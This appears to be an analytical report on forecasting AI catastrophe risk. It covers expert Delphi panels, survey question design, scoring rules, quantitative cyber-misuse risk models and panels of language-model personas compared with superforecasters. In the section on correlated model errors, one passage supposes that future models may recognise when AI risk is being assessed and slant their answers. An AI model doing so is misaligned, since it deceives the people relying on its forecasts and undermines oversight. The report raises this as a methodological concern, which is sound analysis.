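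Who took part also affects the panel's average. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 20% completed the survey. Most other panelists presumably came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Suppose half of all experts would put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and the other half at 5%. If 30% of the more worried half reply but only 10% of the others, the response rate is still 20%, but the panel's average is 20% instead of the 15% average for all experts. Specialists also rated the dangers they study, and people who choose to study a danger may rate it higher than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that their experts have no forecasting record.

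### How the threshold changes the number

The definition of catastrophe probably matters more than the selection of experts. In this Delphi, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, the global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. The organisers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

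An expert who added up losses over five years, instead of imagining a single event, could reach $100 billion fairly easily. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025 alone, though AI caused only part of that. One panellist asked whether harm meant the total or only the increase over a world without AI. An expert's answer could change completely depending on which definition they used.

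The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked the same experts about very different events, and their answers give a sense of how much the definition matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If progress is rapid, the chance is 1%. By 2100, the figures are 2% and 10%.

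Experts in the survey also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was a 62% chance by 2050 and, if the event does happen, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, although a product of two medians is only approximate.

| Who | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
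| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Same | 2030 | 0.35% |
| Ninth survey, experts, slow progress | Same | 2030 | 0.08% |
| Ninth survey, experts, rapid progress | Same | 2030 | 1% |
| Ninth survey, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | about 16% |
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 2030 | 21.5% |

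Changing the event while keeping the same panel raises the probability at least 15-fold. For the same event, experts in 2022 gave a probability 35 times as high as superforecasters did. So the Delphi's 21.5% and the ninth survey's 0.08% could come from people who hold similar views or from people who disagree a great deal, and only asking both panels the same question would show which.

The difference is also partly due to how the estimates were averaged. The Delphi figures are means, which a few high estimates can raise a lot, while the others are medians. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and means and medians differ most when there is such disagreement. They also describe their results as within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but a tenfold margin would cover both 2% and 20%.

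People who repeat the numbers tend to leave out the definitions. Axios opened its story with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions, but left the $100 billion alternative out of that sentence. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one overall probability, because they didn't ask for a joint probability and one event could count under several headings. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were treated as independent, the combined figure would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

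### Scoring people against each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards each of two teams for predicting the other's median forecast. It works well if each team expects the other to work hard at finding the truth, because the best way to predict the other team is then to find the truth too.

Scoring forecasters against another team's median gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs when they expect that team to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects to lose 0.0081 by saying 10% and nothing by saying 1%. If her reason for the higher figure is a published test result, she may expect the other team to find it too, and can raise her forecast without expecting a larger penalty. If her reason is an argument that most people dismiss, she can expect a better score by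 leaving it out.

A person's score therefore partly measures how well they know their peers. The strong believers in AI risk who overestimated other people's forecasts in 2022 would have lost points under such a rule even if they were right about AI. Letting the teams exchange reasons before they forecast would help, since a good argument would then be more likely to move both medians.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used a related idea in its first report, which said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to its "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. According to titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that wording was wrong because the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030.

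The two answers can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she expects a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The survey scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is 36% rather than 23%. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%.

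Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster said he had misread it, so titotal thinks nobody can be sure what the answers mean. The institute corrected the text but defended the question. It argued that the panel's vote in 2030 will be a definite number, while nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". Ezra Karger also argued that if someone will call progress rapid whatever happens, their prediction of what their peers will say is more informative than their own verdict.

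titotal replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel, and suggested asking for both. That seems right. It takes one more question, and the difference between the answers would show how far experts think their colleagues will misjudge events. Karger said the problem had no large effect on the report's results, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of them. It affected only one of 18 questions, but that was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

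Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected that the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since it had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panellists who expected even less progress had no slower scenario to choose. In the ninth survey's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, so the 0.08% figure is not a forecast for a world in which AI stalls.

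### Is lasting disagreement a failure?

The adversarial collaboration did not produce a useful single forecast. The mean of its 22 final forecasts is 12% and the median is 2.2%. No participant gave 2.2%, which is the midpoint between the forecasts of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group. Both figures depend on the institute's decision to recruit 11 people from each side. A minister is better off knowing that the participants formed two groups, with forecasts near 0.1% and near 20%, and why they differ.

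For some decisions, the difference between the estimates doesn't matter much. Even if the risk is only 0.12%, as the sceptics estimated, a safeguard that cut it by a tenth would save nearly a million lives on average, assuming the catastrophe would kill almost everyone. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. The disagreement matters more for expensive measures, such as halting AI development for decades, which could be worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.12%.

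Scientists who have worked with their opponents also tend to value a deeper understanding of the problem, even without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that this was the most common outcome, with no clear winner. All 29 had finished their projects, so the sample excludes projects that broke down over a dispute.

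Still, the two groups can't both be close to the truth, and understanding each other doesn't make either of them more accurate. Their disagreement is most useful if they commit to revising their views later. The participants wrote down how much particular events would change their estimates, and most of the questions about those events will resolve by 2030. The biosecurity experts in the earlier surveys may not have raised their estimates as much as they had said they would once AI passed the virology test. If these participants also revise their estimates less than they said they would, that will be good evidence that their stated reasons were not what kept them apart.

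## Elicited estimates in AI risk models and panels of language models

The forecasters in those projects mostly gave one probability for a whole catastrophe. Risk modellers instead split a harmful event into steps, ask experts about each step and multiply the answers. People who disagree can then see which step they disagree about. The drawback is that this method needs many estimates, and researchers have begun asking language models instead of people to provide them.

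### From attack steps to yearly damage

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a rare disaster into smaller failures that engineers could estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one of the nine. In that attack, a gang of about ten professionals breaks into a small company's network, copies and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

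The expected damage per year is the product of four factors. The numbers here are invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $180 million | 3.6 |

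No single factor doubles, but the damage more than triples.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. The attackers have to get in, run their code, gain administrator rights, move to other machines and so on, and failure at any step ends the attack. The ransomware model has ten factors when these steps are counted separately.

To account for AI, the researchers linked each factor to one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, experts estimated what the factor would be if criminals had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

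Rating ten factors at five capability levels requires 50 estimates. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers for each estimate, so an expert might have to supply 200 numbers and then revise them after a discussion. The researchers reduced the work by leaving out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Nine of the 43 specialists they invited took part.

A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them, and mixing experts would hide that.

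### What the discussion changed

Superforecasters ran the workshop between the two rounds. Some of the most useful points raised there had little to do with AI's abilities. One was that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. No AI removes that barrier. Others answered that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download, but the reply was that victims take a threat seriously when they know the gang's name.

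*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) later reanalysed the experts' numbers. (This is not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiments, and Fritz also co-wrote the cyberattack study.) Its measure of the spread between experts fell by about a quarter after the discussion, from 0.73 to 0.55. Nobody knows the true values, so the narrower spread could reflect learning or herding.

Murray and colleagues also tested judgment by reasoning that experts whose best guesses are far from everyone else's should give wider ranges. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, since a dissenter may know something the others don't. Two other patterns look more like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the estimate without it, and another expert gave the same answer at all five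 capability levels. An automatic check could have flagged both while the experts were still answering.

### How errors build up

Suppose an estimate is the product of ten factors, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If they all point the same way, as they will for an expert who overrates AI in general, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

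The steps of an attack can also depend on each other. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 60%, and multiplying five of these gives 7.8%. But the skilled gangs complete the whole attack 59% of the time and the unskilled ones 0.2%, so the overall success rate is 30%. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate nearly four times too low because the gangs that reach the later steps are mostly skilled.

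Murray and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before. That works if experts picture only the gangs that got that far, which is hard to do 50 times in a row. According to Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, most current models treat their factors as independent. Modelling the links properly is laborious, because ten factors have 45 pairs, so the workshop's participants doubted that more detailed models are always better.

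### Nine specialists and five personas

Murray and colleagues also put the ransomware questions to a simulated panel. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them.

The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if three quantities are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. In some comparisons, the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

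Neither total has been checked against real damage, so the gap doesn't show which panel was better. The human figure depends heavily on extreme answers, since more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below their average. The language model sometimes gave a lower figure for a stronger AI than for a weaker one, which makes no sense when the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can.

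Discussion also seems to help a simulated panel less than a human one. In early trials, showing the personas each other's estimates and asking them again did not significantly change quality, so the researchers used a single round.

The other eight models rest on simulated experts alone, with one human specialist looking for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, it lowered it, partly because of how the language model gave its ranges. Murray and colleagues calculate the mean of a quantity as

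(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the estimate without AI ranges from 10 to 500 attacks, with a best guess of 100 and a mean of 152. For the case with AI, the model raises the best guess to 105 but narrows the range to between 60 and 150. The mean falls to 105, so AI appears to cut attacks by 31% even though the best guess rose. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

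Numbers at least make mistakes easier to find. In their companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly damage figures don't change, reviewers will know that something is wrong. The workshop's participants were less hopeful about this check because sources differ so widely in the losses they report.

### A Delphi without people

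Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi procedure. Five language-model personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, read the same evidence, and each gives an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model summarises the answers and arguments without names, and the personas then revise their estimates. A human Delphi typically takes three to four months, while this one can run again whenever the evidence changes.

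The true answers are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz instead tested the method on three hacking benchmarks with published scores. They hid one AI agent's score and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The panels' estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the remaining scores.

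This is good evidence that language models can judge how well an AI will do on a test. It is weak evidence about Delphi, because the panels answered in a single round, with no feedback or revision. The panellists' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest miss came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel could see, and forecasts of future AI risk nearly always involve AI that is better than any the forecasters have seen.

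Lorenz and Fritz then removed information to see whether the estimates got worse, as they should. The correlation on two benchmarks fell below zero when the agents' names were hidden. Showing the names again restored most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. The panels were therefore relying mainly on prior information about particular AI systems. They would have no such information about the AI in a risk model, because it doesn't exist yet.

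They also tested whether the simulated panels agreed with human experts. In an earlier study of malware development, two human panels had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one of them, and Opus 4.1 within 12.8. On the ransomware questions, both simulated panels matched the human medians well for probabilities and less well for counts.

The simulated panels' ransom estimates were far too low at first because most personas started from the wrong figure. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but the written reasoning showed that four of the five personas in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

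Finding that ambiguity was useful, and few human panels leave such a complete record. But the researchers looked for it because the personas' answers disagreed with the experts'. If the personas had misread another question in a way that happened to match the human median, the researchers would have had no reason to check. Fixing misreadings only where the personas and experts disagree makes their agreement look more impressive than it is.

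Agreement with human experts doesn't show that a simulated panel is accurate, because the true values are unknown and the language model was trained on much of what the experts have read. In a third test, on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels estimated about 65 millimetres and the human experts estimated 120, and either figure could be closer to the truth. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests can rule out a bad estimator but can't prove that an estimator is good.

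### An automated estimate of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began publishing language models' forecasts of catastrophe. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

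The main question is whether AI will be the immediate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The table compares the first forecasts with those of the institute's human expert panel, which answered a similar question a few months earlier.

| By | Median of four models | Median human expert |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | not given |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
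| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' figures imply that risk peaks at about 0.29% a year between 2031 and 2050, roughly thirty times the risk in the first year, then roughly halves for the rest of the century. No past forecast tests that pattern.

The median obscures large differences among the four forecasts. For 2050, they range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A minister who consulted only Opus 5 would see a lower risk estimate than the human experts gave.

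The institute also has each model forecast the best score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, and then the risk of catastrophe by 2030 if that score turns out high or low. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, the risk they forecast rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The score for March 2027 will soon be known. If it's high, the institute can check whether the same models raise their risk forecasts by as much as their conditional forecasts implied, which the biosecurity experts may not have done.

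### Have language models caught up with superforecasters?

The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because of results on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. Half of the benchmark's questions concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

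A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which makes them statistically indistinguishable but doesn't rule out a modest gap. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with predictions that systems made later on other questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and has promised a new round with superforecasters.

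Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected within days. It argued in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from people who worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but its objection to the word "parity" is fair, because the comparison is between today's best AI systems and superforecasters working without much of what makes them good.

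Good Judgment also suspected that the systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price with each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had correlated with those prices at 0.994. A *Financial Times* test that Good Judgment describes also suggests copying. An AI system forecasting US interest-rate decisions did as well as the market, and its explanations relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with a rate cut in September 2025, to which superforecasters gave 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. But moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, so one such success is very weak evidence of better forecasting.

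In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) measured how much entrants add to the market. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. After a correction for running so many tests, none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would be significantly more accurate if it were the only entry tested.

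This comparison was a little harsh. Dominus describes it as a test against the price that entrants saw, but the scores behind the 442 use the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The conclusion is weaker against the older price but still holds, since 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying that price would have.

On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without a market price and 68.1 with one. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The score without a price matters most for AI risk, because long-term markets on extinction are unreliable and AI catastrophe therefore has no trustworthy price to copy. The Outlook's models are newer and can search the web, which should help. But their searches will also turn up the human experts' published forecasts, so the two columns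 in the table may not be independent.

The systems that the institute called indistinguishable from superforecasters came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's purpose-built system breaks questions into parts, filters sources and combines several models. The Outlook's four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic and do their own research, so the other systems' results don't by themselves show how accurate these models are.

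Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between bots and professional forecasters on short-term questions. Good Judgment noted in July that the professionals had always won by a large margin. In the summer 2026 contest they finished ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin. Large teams of bots did worse than a team of the ten best bots, which fits the tournament finding that choosing good forecasters matters more than adding mediocre ones.

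### Five personas, one set of errors

A panel of language models is easy to enlarge, but its errors may be highly correlated because the models learned from much the same text. The actual correlation for questions about catastrophe is unknown, but if the errors of the Outlook's four models correlated at 0.8, the four would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters.

*Scalable Delphi* has the best evidence on what makes estimates differ within a panel of language models. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel saw the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Assigning a model a persona, such as malware analyst, therefore produces a small difference of opinion, most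 of which disappears after feedback.

An organiser who ran five personas on one model would see near-unanimity and might mistake it for confidence. Lorenz and Fritz advise looking instead at the first round and at the disagreement between models. By that standard, the Outlook is better designed than a panel of personas, since it uses four models and publishes each one's forecasts. But it picks them for general capability, and all four come from two companies. Aitchison and colleagues found that a model whose forecasts differ from the rest can help a team more than a more accurate one. Adding a somewhat weaker model from a third company could therefore improve the median more than adding another strong one from the same two.

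All language models might share some errors. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the systems estimating the risk are the same kind of system that poses it. Future models may also recognise when someone is assessing AI risk and slant their answers. A benchmark on other topics, such as share prices, would not reveal this, because a model could still forecast those honestly. Human experts who work for AI companies also have a stake in the answer, but a panel can recruit experts who work elsewhere.

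### From share prices to catastrophes

Even if language models matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, that would be little evidence of their accuracy on probabilities below 1%, where large relative errors barely affect the Brier score. Giving 3% to events whose true chance is 0.3% worsens the score by only about 0.0007 per question on average. The superforecasters' lead over the market in Dominus's analysis was 0.0173, more than twenty times as large. A system could therefore match superforecasters on the whole benchmark even if its probability for every rare event were off by a factor of ten. The models' 6% for 2050 differs from the human experts' 2% by only a factor of three.

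The questions in a risk model are instead about how often an attack would succeed if criminals had an AI with a certain ability, and no single event can settle them. The hidden-score test in *Scalable Delphi* comes closest to checking such estimates, but it covers only benchmark scores. Human forecasters in the laboratory trial expected too much of AI when they went from scores to harm.

That step can be tested in part. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of controlled trials, such as trials in which novice hackers attempt a task with and without AI. A simulated panel and a human panel could separately predict the results before they are public. If both overestimated AI's help by the same amount, their agreement on the ransomware model would be much less reassuring.
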